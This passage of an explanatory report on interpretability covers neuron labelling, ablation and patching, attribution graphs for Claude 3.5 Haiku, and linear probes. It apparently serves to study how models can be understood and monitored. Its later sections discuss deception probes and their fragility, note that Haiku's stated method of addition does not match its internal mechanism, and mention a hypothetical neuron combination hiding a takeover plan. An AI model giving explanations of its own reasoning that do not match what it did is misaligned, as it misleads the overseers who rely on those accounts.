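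The reconstruction was also incomplete. When researchers replace the activations at one layer with the autoencoder's approximation, the model predicts text less well. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that, even with the best autoencoders of the time, the model usually became as bad at this as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. An explanation covering several layers would need several autoencoders, and their errors could accumulate. He thought that outsiders missed this because papers reported the increase in prediction error on a scale that made it look small. Leo Gao, another researcher, basically agreed. Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, also found the point plausible, but warned that converting an error into lost computing power is difficult.

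A fault could lie in whatever the dictionary fails to reproduce, and then no feature would reveal it. There were also doubts about the features that the method does find, because sparse autoencoders can score well on common quality measures even when trained on a network with random weights.

Chris Olah wrote in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024 that superposition had been the most important open problem a year earlier, and that researchers had since made very significant progress on it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which raises the question of whether researchers needed to solve superposition at all. If this finding holds, neurons have a clear advantage over sparse autoencoders, because they are part of the model and leave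 no reconstruction error.

### The cat and car neuron again

Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an American start-up that studies the insides of AI models. He helped publish some of the best-known evidence for superposition, but now believes that he and his colleagues misread it.

His new reading is that the cat and car neuron detects V shapes. A cat's face narrows towards the chin, and the front of a car can have a similar outline. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and that rounded shapes push its activity in the opposite direction. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

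These extra cases matter because a clever person can find something in common between almost any two objects. "V shape" is a better explanation than "cats and cars" only if it correctly sorts other images, and it seems to. It also suggests a test for when the network mistakes a cat for a car. An engineer can alter the outline of the cat's face and see whether the mistake goes away. The old description was not wrong, however. According to a 30 October revision of the essay, described in Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the neuron still detects cats and cars, and the V shape is what they share.

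A second classic example, from a 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and others, is a car feature that seemed to spread out over a set of neurons for dogs. Under the superposition hypothesis, the network was storing the car in an unusual combination of neurons, from which later neurons would recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads this combination and that, as far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit of the same kind.

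The better evidence comes from networks that Cammarata trained himself. The last layer of the original InceptionV1 had almost no neurons that people could easily interpret. He retrained the network with later improvements to its architecture, but with the same size and data, and reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He also trained versions that differed in size by a factor of 300, and found that neurons in the smaller versions covered broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one might have neurons for particular kinds of car. If networks overloaded their neurons when they ran out of room, neurons in the smaller versions should instead have had more unrelated meanings.

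Cammarata calls his alternative recursive generalization. During training, a neuron that is useful for one thing extends to a related thing, then to something related to that. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" had been combined at random. The two theories predict that neurons develop differently, so researchers can compare them by following neurons through training. Cammarata says he finds this branching pattern wherever he looks, including in the least legible neurons of the original InceptionV1.

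There is some evidence against neurons as units of explanation even in image models. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares the neurons of AlexNet, an early image classifier, with principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. Explanations based on the principal components were more complete and easier to interpret. Cammarata blames old architectures for much of the mess, so he could accept this result for AlexNet and still expect a different one for a newer network.

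His argument also leaves room for superposition in the residual stream, where it is hard to avoid. The language model sketched earlier in this report has 800,000 neurons, which all write to a residual stream only 4,000 numbers wide. Even if each neuron had one job, and each job were different, their output directions could not all be at right angles, because the stream would hold more features than it has dimensions. Researchers would then not need to untangle the MLPs, but the information that passes between layers could still overlap.

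### What the 90% counts

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the model's "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The ReLU neurons described at the start of this report are never negative, but many current models use SwiGLU neurons, which take two readings of the stream r and multiply them:

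h = SiLU(g · r) × (u · r), where SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

The first factor is the gate. Its value is about 1.76 when g · r is 2, and about −0.03 when g · r is −5. The second factor, u · r, can have either sign. With the gate at 1.76, a value of 3 for u · r gives h = 5.3, and a value of −3 gives h = −5.3. The neuron then adds h times a fixed list of numbers v to the stream, so it adds a multiple of v at its positive pole and subtracts one at its negative pole. Since different inputs can drive the two poles, it is reasonable to label them separately. But a neuron with a different function at each pole then counts as two successes, even though it has no single function.

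This is one reason not to compare the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that Cammarata's own project at OpenAI found interpretable in 2023. That project used GPT-2 XL, a much older model. A language model wrote an explanation for each neuron, and the project scored how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activity. The two estimates therefore differ in model, unit and test. The blogger thezvi also objected, in *I Can See Everything*, that the jump from 1.7% to 90% was not like for like.

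| Year | Model | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons that were interpretable by the project's most generous measure | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | about 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Poles with one main job | about 90% |

The middle row, which Hindustan Times reports, is the closest to a fair comparison because it keeps the model fixed, and it still shows a very large rise. We can't tell how much of the rise comes from better tools, because the criterion is different. A neuron can have one main meaning even when a written description of it predicts the neuron's activity badly.

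According to IBTimes UK, Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thought the essay defined a neuron with a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still looked polysemantic to him. His doubt is understandable. The essay includes a neuron for the sense of righteousness people feel when a bargain purchase works better than the expensive alternative. A description that specific may be correct, but allowing such elaborate labels makes it easier to fit one to a mixture of meanings. Similarly, "iy" and "do it yourself" have a common history, but they are not obviously a single concept.

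Cammarata concedes part of this. He writes that the share depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what one regards as one thing. A neuron for the Titanic, for instance, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. He says he included a number only because early readers felt lost without one, and he thinks the more important question is why things share a neuron. An investigator would also want to know whether the rest of the network responds to them in the same way. A single label for "diy" and "do it yourself" is safe to use if later neurons respond to both alike. Otherwise, the label hides a distinction that could matter in a particular error.

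### Testing written descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) study what neurons do by tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use its output. They group the cases in which a neuron's connections are similar and call each group a mode. Most neurons have either a single mode or one that accounts for nearly all of their causal effect. Some have several modes, and the paper describes a few neurons as genuinely polysemantic.

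The model studied, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, is a mixture of experts. Each layer has many separate MLP blocks, called experts, and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. Each layer also has a shared expert that processes every token.

In the first experiment, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the expert activations to zero on each pass through the model. The loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, rose by only 2.9%, so a few strong activations account for most of the experts' effect at any moment. The removed neurons still matter, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be strong on the next. Neurons have most of their effect when they are above the 97th percentile of their own range or below the 3rd. An investigator can therefore start with the strong activations and set the rest aside.

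This is encouraging for explaining typical behaviour, but a failure may not be typical. The loss is averaged over mostly ordinary text, so it could barely change even if the model completely lost a rare ability. Bushnaq's warning about scales also applies, because for a model that already predicts well, a loss increase of a few per cent can be equivalent to undoing a fair amount of training.

The other experiments tested written descriptions. AI agents experimented on neurons and described each one in plain language. A second model, the judge, then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire on a given passage. It was right 95% of the time when it had to distinguish passages that activate the neuron from random text. This test is fairly easy because a description can be too broad and still pass. Suppose a neuron responds only to Colorado but is described as responding to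 American states. The judge would still distinguish a passage about Colorado from a random recipe or a piece of code, and the mistake would show only on a passage about another state, such as Kansas. Even with 95% accuracy, most of the judge's alarms could be false in practice. If a neuron fires in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is wrong about 5% of the passages where it fires and 5% of those where it doesn't, the judge will raise about fifty false alarms for each real case.

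Simulation is a harder test. The researchers removed a neuron's activity, which made the model's predictions worse, and then replaced it with values that a model had estimated for each token from the description. In passages where the neuron was strongly active, the estimates recovered 73% of the damage that the researchers considered restorable. For example, if removing the neuron raised the loss by 0.10 and 0.08 of that was considered restorable, the description would recover about 0.058. This shows that the description captures much of what makes the neuron useful to the model, because a vague label could not supply the right values at the right tokens. But the missing 27% may matter when an explanation involves hundreds of neurons, and the test does not cover weaker activity.

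The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is strong evidence that a description names something that activates the neuron, though it cannot rule out other triggers. The study's appendix describes a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, to tornadoes. A description that mentioned only Colorado could do well on all of these tests and still mislead someone investigating a model's mistake about the weather.

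### More neurons in larger models

All of these sparsity results came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the measurement on 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixtures of experts. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%.

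In all four families of dense models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons as the smallest, so the number needed still rose about twentyfold.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
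| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number of neurons matters more than the percentage to someone who has to read the explanation. Reading descriptions of 286,000 neurons, at one per second, would take about 79 hours for a single token. Software could do the reading, and the cause of one error may involve a small fraction of these neurons. Even so, a falling percentage does not mean larger models are getting simpler to explain.

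In the study, inneratom-ai also questions the original figure of 7.8%. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts that the router had chosen, but they left the shared expert fully active. Counting the shared expert's neurons raised the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, so that weak ones in the shared expert were also dropped, the share fell to 12%. The claim that a minority of neurons does most of the computation still holds, but that minority is larger than first reported.

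The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If an expert receives only certain kinds of token, its neurons will respond only to those kinds. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai did not run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on token identity, so this explanation may not apply to it.

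None of this refutes the claim that most poles have one main job. Every neuron could have a clear purpose even if a network used 286,000 of them on a token, and using only fifty would not guarantee that anyone understood them. inneratom-ai has announced a separate study of the 90% estimate.

### What a neuron adds to the output

Most attempts to label neurons begin with the inputs that activate them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines their outputs instead. A neuron may respond to many inputs, but it always adds or subtracts the same list of numbers, v, which limits how many different things it can contribute.

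One neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, pushes the output towards the word "John" in a question about a password-cracking tool and in a question about the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper. From the input side, software for breaking passwords and the New Testament look like a perfect example of polysemanticity. From the output side, the neuron does one simple thing. An automatic description of what activates it did not mention John at all. (The neuron does this at its negative pole, so it writes "John" by subtracting v.)

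Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This figure doesn't count neurons that contribute unrelated concepts at different times, or the two different uses of "John". The finding supports reading a neuron by its output, but it can't settle the disagreement between Cammarata and Nanda because it doesn't measure what the neuron responds to. A neuron could respond to a messy mixture of inputs and still have a simple effect.

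They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning in most layers, so an investigator can compare neurons from different depths without translating between them. A companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tests such neurons on safety tasks.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong, so a single neuron rarely stores a fact by itself. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so an investigator who examines all of them may be able to see how the model reached its answer. But switching off only the neuron with the best label will often change nothing, which may lead the investigator to conclude wrongly that it had no part in the answer.

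Cammarata suggests that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding one part, because explaining each part narrows down the possible explanations for the others. Nanda doubts that labels for individual neurons will together provide a guarantee. Hindustan Times reports an example in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Both labels would be correct, but they would not reveal the plan.

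## How do researchers trace what components do together?

Researchers can label two neurons correctly and still not know what happens when both are active. Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering a network into three steps: splitting it into parts, describing what the parts do and how they interact, and testing those descriptions. Researchers usually study interactions by changing one component and watching what changes elsewhere in the network. Since 2025, they have also been able to estimate the chain of steps behind a single predicted token.

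### Switching a component off

To ablate a component, a researcher has to choose a value to replace its output. Using zero, the obvious choice, can give misleading results. Suppose a neuron's value always lies between 9 and 11, and the variation within that range carries information about the input. Setting the value to 0 removes that information, but it also gives the later layers a value they never received in training. This may break the behaviour even if it doesn't depend on the information removed.

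*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, lists mean, random and resample ablation as alternatives. Mean ablation would set this neuron to about 10. Mean ablation works less well for a neuron that is always either 0 or 20, because 10 is also an abnormal value for that neuron. Resample ablation copies in the neuron's value from another input, so the network at least receives a value that the neuron does produce.

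### Copying an activation from another run

In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. The technique has several names, including "causal tracing", which is common in work on editing a model's facts (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*).

*PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, gives an example with three runs. In the first two, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". In the third, it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but the investigator replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the matching activation from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to shift the answer in this context. Researchers normally repeat the third run for many layers, tokens and pairs of prompts.

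To compare the results, they put them on a common scale. The run with the behaviour of interest is the clean run, here the one about the Eiffel Tower, and the other is the corrupted run. Take the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome" as the measure. Then

normalised effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the measure is 4 in the clean run, −2 in the corrupted run and 2.5 in the patched run. The effect is then (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. A value of 0 would mean the patch didn't change the measure, and a value of 1 would mean it fully restored the clean result.

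So for this pair of prompts, copying this one activation moved the measure three quarters of the way to its clean value. That effect isn't the component's share of the computation, because the effects of different components can add up to more than 1. If three components pass the same information along a chain, for example, each may have an effect of 0.75. The component may also only relay a fact that an earlier one retrieved. And the model may work without it, because another component could do the same job.

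The choice of measure can also hide which score a patch changed. Suppose the scores for "Paris" and "Rome" are 10 and 6 in the clean run, 5 and 7 in the corrupted run, and 5 and 2.5 in the patched run. The differences are the same as above, so the effect is again 0.75. But the patch only lowered the score for "Rome" and left the score for "Paris" at 5, the same as in the corrupted run.

### Why one test at a time is not enough

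According to *PatchLens*, an unchanged output means the relevant information was somewhere else. This is a safe conclusion only if components act separately. Suppose a behaviour depends on two components, A and B. In one network, either is sufficient, and in another, both are necessary.

| Test | Either is sufficient | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Remove A only | Still works | Fails |
| Remove B only | Still works | Fails |
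| Remove both | Fails | Fails |
| Remove both, then restore A | Works again | Still fails |

In the first network, an investigator who removes components one at a time would conclude that neither has anything to do with the behaviour. In the second, an investigator who restores them one at a time would make the same mistake. Doing both kinds of test catches either case. The size of the interaction is

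interaction = effect of removing both − effect of removing A − effect of removing B

If a complete failure counts as 1, the interaction is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 in the first network and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 in the second. The interaction would be zero if the effects added up.

A network with three interchangeable components would still work if researchers removed any two, and a large model has too many neurons to test even every pair. Researchers therefore need other evidence about which combinations to try.

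### Networks that compensate for damage

Language models contain this kind of redundancy. In 2022, Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found attention heads that copy the name "Mary" to the end of the sentence. When they ablated these heads, other heads that had done little of the copying took over much of it. The researchers called these backup heads.

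In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) found something similar for whole attention layers. When they ablated one layer, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so encourages it to develop backups. Ablating a layer affected only a few later layers, which makes it easier to find the ones that compensate.

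Ablating a head can also have a reduced effect without a spare part replacing it. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers tend to lower the score of the most likely token. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the score for "Mary", and a late MLP subtracts half of the total, which leaves 3. If an investigator ablates one head, the total before the MLP falls to 3 and the MLP subtracts only 1.5, so the final score is 1.5. Removing a head that added 3 therefore lowers the final score by only 1.5, even though the other head's contribution hasn't changed. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) study such effects further.

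Geneticists have the same difficulty. Deleting a single gene usually doesn't stop baker's yeast from growing in the laboratory, sometimes because a related gene does the same job and sometimes because another chemical pathway produces the same result. Geneticists call two genes synthetic lethal if a cell survives losing either one but dies if it loses both, which corresponds to the table's first column. The test conditions also matter. A gene that seems dispensable when food is plentiful may be vital when food is scarce, and a component may similarly seem dispensable only because of the prompts a researcher chose.

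Compensation is easier to study in a neural network than in a living cell. A cell can adjust to the loss of a protein over time, for instance by producing more of another. An ablated network keeps the same weights, so any compensation happens within a single pass, as later layers respond to their changed inputs. A researcher can record the activations with and without the ablation and see exactly which ones differ.

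### Building an attribution graph

Patching can also test the connection between two components. In path patching, the investigator changes only what one component passes to the other. Testing every connection this way would take too long, so researchers at Anthropic developed a method that estimates all of them at once for a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024.

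They start by building a replacement model. A second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, learns to do the job of the MLPs with sparse features that are easier to interpret than neurons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in the network, whereas a transcoder reads the stream before an MLP and imitates what the MLP adds to it. In this version, a feature that reads the stream at one layer can contribute to the imitated output of that layer and of every later one:

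ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Here a(k) is the list of feature values at layer k, W(k→ℓ) is the table that converts them into a contribution to layer ℓ, and ŷ(ℓ) is the imitation of that layer's MLP output. Letting a feature contribute to several layers shortens the explanation when a model strengthens the same concept over many layers. For a prompt about Copenhagen, separate transcoders for each layer produced a chain of seven Copenhagen steps, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. But if the original model does use several steps, the shorter explanation hides them.

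The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. The imitation is imperfect, and its errors build up from layer to layer. In a smaller 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of the test prompts, which excluded prompts that the original got wrong or that were very easy for it. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation. They also fix the attention patterns and the rescaling factors at their values from the original run. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the original output for that prompt, but this is no evidence that the two models work the same way, because the corrections guarantee the match.

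The next step is to draw the graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely output tokens. The strength of a connection from node s to node t is

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the value of the source and w(s→t) is the total weight of the direct paths between the two. If one feature has a value of 3 and a weight of 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to its target. If another has a value of 2 and a weight of −0.25, it contributes −0.5. Together they give the target an input of 1. The contributions add up this neatly only because the attention patterns and rescaling factors are fixed.

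A short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the team prunes the graph. An algorithm estimates each node's influence on the output, including influence that passes through other nodes. If feature X supplies 60% of the input to the output node, and feature Y supplies half of the input to X, the path through X adds 0.3 to Y's influence. The algorithm removes the least influential nodes and connections. Pruning typically eliminates about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by 20%. Researchers then manually group features with similar roles.

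Finally, they check the graph by intervening on the original model. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contains a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. If Haiku uses a representation of the state to reach the answer, changing the state should change the capital. The researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and Haiku answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence for the intermediate step. The graph also contains a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so a shortcut operated alongside the longer path. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel paths on almost every prompt they examined, so the redundancy that makes ablations misleading is normal.

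Some successful checks are less convincing than others, because the experiments hold some layers fixed during an intervention, which guarantees some of the predicted effects on other features. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output. They also usually picked the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect. In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another with the measured effects of ablation. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the graphs ranked every effect correctly. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after an intervention but much worse many layers later.

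### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can run all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and record when each feature is active. For 36 + 59, the graph shows several parallel paths. One computes the last digit: features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates features for a sum ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the answer, and one leads to a feature for sums near 92. The model combines these results and correctly answers 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

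The combination feature acts like an entry in a memorised table. This intermediate step is necessary because a feature adds up its inputs before applying its threshold. If a feature took its input directly from the two numbers to detect sums of 5, its combined input for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would equal its combined input for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two pairs were both above its threshold, at least one of the other two would be as well, so the feature would also respond to a wrong sum.

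The researchers then set groups of features in the original model to the negative of their usual values. Doing this to the features for a number ending in 6 weakened the last-digit path and left the estimate of size mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. This doesn't show that the model used the 9 twice, because suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, when using the 6 twice would have given 92. The experiment supports separate paths for the last digit and the size, but it doesn't give a rule that predicts every error.

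When someone asked Haiku how it got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but it doesn't match the graph. The researchers found the same internal features when they traced the answer within this longer conversation. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learns to add by a separate process. An engineer who asked the model why it had answered 98 instead would therefore learn little, because its explanation would point to the carrying step, while the experiment suggests checking the last-digit path.

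The combination feature for 6 and 9 is also active well outside arithmetic exercises. In one citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature helped the model predict the year 1995. When the researchers swapped the feature for one that combines 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. So someone who switched the feature off to correct an arithmetic error could also cause errors in the model's citations.

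Ameisen and colleagues point out that other researchers had already found a similar collection of rough methods for addition by studying neurons, which makes the result more credible. But Ameisen's team made many mistakes when they labelled the addition features from example texts alone. For instance, they labelled a feature for the combination of 6 and 9 as a feature for any sum ending in 5. They could correct such mistakes by testing every sum, but nobody can test every case of a concept such as refusal.

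### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even in these the graphs explain only a small fraction of what the model does. Someone diagnosing a failure can't choose a convenient prompt, so their success rate could well be lower. It may also be higher if they can rewrite the prompt and still reproduce the failure.

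One cause is the error terms, which feed into other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a trace stops when it reaches one. The team gave Haiku a request for malicious software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters, and Haiku refused. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The transcoder had presumably learned little about such unusual text. This is a serious weakness for diagnosis, because models often fail on unusual inputs.

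Because the method holds the attention patterns fixed, the graph shows what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to one place rather than another. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku in what year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature marking option B as correct, but it didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year. The researchers had to do further manual work to find some of the missing steps.

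The graphs also leave out inactive features unless someone adds them. Sometimes a model answers because other features have suppressed a signal to decline, as in the circuit the team found for hallucinations, and a graph of active features would not show this. Graphs from different prompts are also hard to combine. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no single feature active on all of them. Several narrower features were active on different prompts, so the same mechanism can look different from one prompt to the next.

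Reading a graph takes time too. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can sometimes spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting any lengthy checks. When it announced the research, Anthropic estimated that the work takes a few hours even for prompts of only tens of words.

### Replications and longer traces

In May 2025 Anthropic released software that produces attribution graphs for popular open models, so that other researchers could test the method. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* applied its own implementation of the method to a behavior that Hanna and colleagues had partly explained in 2023. GPT-2 Small completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that raise the scores of years after the starting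 year and lower the scores of earlier ones.

Goodfire's replacement model predicted the right token 59% of the time, which Goodfire considered consistent with Anthropic's results. Goodfire found interpretable features for large numbers, and some unexpected ones for odd and even numbers. But the feature with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the starting year. It could promote 62 even when the war had started in 90. This is a puzzling difference from what Hanna and colleagues found, though it may arise because no single feature has to perform the whole comparison, or because Goodfire chose its features from one prompt while Hanna and colleagues used many. Still, the replication is stronger evidence that the method finds relevant features than that those features interact as the original neurons do, because different circuits can sometimes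 account for the same behaviour.

Tracing through a model's own MLP neurons, as Arora and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues did in 2026, may remove one of the limits because the trace has no error terms. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than transcoder features on all their measures, but they used different models from the 2026 work and a simple cut-off that discarded weakly active neurons. A trace through neurons can follow information through an attention head, but it still doesn't explain why the head attended where it did.

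The AI agents that Tigges and colleagues used to describe neurons could save some labour by preparing labels before a person opens a graph, though any errors in the labels would carry over into the explanation. Long answers are harder to deal with. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still describe models as capable of reasoning that researchers cannot trace. Each attribution graph explains one token, so at one to two hours per graph, tracing all of a 500-token answer would take 500 to 1,000 hours. An investigator therefore has to choose a few tokens to trace before knowing where the reasoning went wrong.

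## Can internal states be read without working out the mechanism?

Tracing how a model produces one token can take a person hours. Finding out what information the activations contain at some point, without working out how the network computed it, is much quicker. An engineer might want to know whether a model that outputs a false answer also represents the correct one, or whether it represents a safety test as a test. Researchers look for this information with classifiers, tools that turn activations into lists of words, and models that describe activations in sentences.

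### The linear probe

To build a linear probe, an investigator picks a layer and a token and records the activations there as a list of numbers x. The probe then computes

p = σ(w · x + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A probe computes p = σ(w · x + b), where x is the activation, w is a list of weights as long as x, b is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose x is (2, 1), w is (1.5, −1) and b is −0.5. Then w · x + b = 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p = σ(1.5) ≈ 0.82. If the probe is meant to detect lies, this score suggests that the activation comes from a lie.

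Training needs labelled examples, such as 500 lies and 500 honest answers. The loss is −ln p for a lie and −ln(1 − p) for an honest answer, so the loss for the example above is 0.20 if the answer was a lie and 1.70 if it was honest. Training adjusts w and b to lower the average loss and does not change the language model. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC (or AUROC), which is the chance that a random bad case gets a higher score than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

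A high AUC shows that the information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it, as with the idle neuron h3 in the small example network. To test whether a model uses what a probe has found, an investigator can remove the component of x that lies along w:

x′ = x − ((w · x) / (w · w)) w

If ablating the direction changes the behaviour, the model probably relies on that direction. If the behaviour stays the same, a backup may be compensating, as in other ablations. Repairing a fault requires knowing its cause, but monitoring requires only a correlation that still holds on new data.

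### Probes on unfamiliar data

The main difficulty is whether the correlation holds. *Rift* (2026) describes a lie probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. The data were honest and false answers about 12 facts each in geography, science and history. After training on the geography answers, the probe separated lies from honest answers perfectly in the other two subjects. But the lies in all three subjects followed the same template, and the paper warns that the probe may have learned the template instead of a general sign of lying. A stricter test would train the probe on one format of lying and test it on another.

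*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) examined how much such surface features matter in Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. Probes with ordinary training data were fragile, and they seemed to get worse as the models grew. When Kumar added training examples in a variety of styles, the average AUROC on styles absent from the training data was between 0.979 and 0.983 for both the 4-billion and the 27-billion model. So the fragility came from narrow training data, not from the probe's simplicity or the model's size. This helps developers who can anticipate how the data will vary. But a new style of writing is a milder change than a new kind of deception, and developers have few natural examples of a model deceiving someone for reasons of its own.

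### Do sparse-autoencoder features make better probes?

A probe can also take a sparse autoencoder's feature values as its input instead of the raw activations. If the autoencoder already had a feature for harmful requests, the probe would have little left to learn and might rely less on coincidental patterns in its training data. Two groups tested this idea in 2025, and their results were disappointing.

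Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, using test data that differed from the training data. Sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary linear probes, which also took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over simple baselines in the difficult conditions where they had expected one. In a blog post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that they had wanted the autoencoders to do better, but that promising gains repeatedly disappeared once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

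The result makes sense in hindsight. An autoencoder computes its feature values from x, so they cannot contain information that x lacks, and they may omit some that x has. The features could help only by putting the information in a form that is easier to use.

The remaining argument for autoencoder features is that they may reveal something nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe finds only what someone has labelled in advance. This is a fair argument, and comparing classifiers can't refute it. However, Kantamneni and colleagues also tried two tasks closer to discovery, identifying spurious correlations and finding poor-quality datasets, and simple methods without autoencoders did about as well. They say they can't rule out that the features are useful for other tasks. Defenders of the features therefore need cases in which a feature led someone to a fault that simpler methods would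 have missed.

### Turning activations into words

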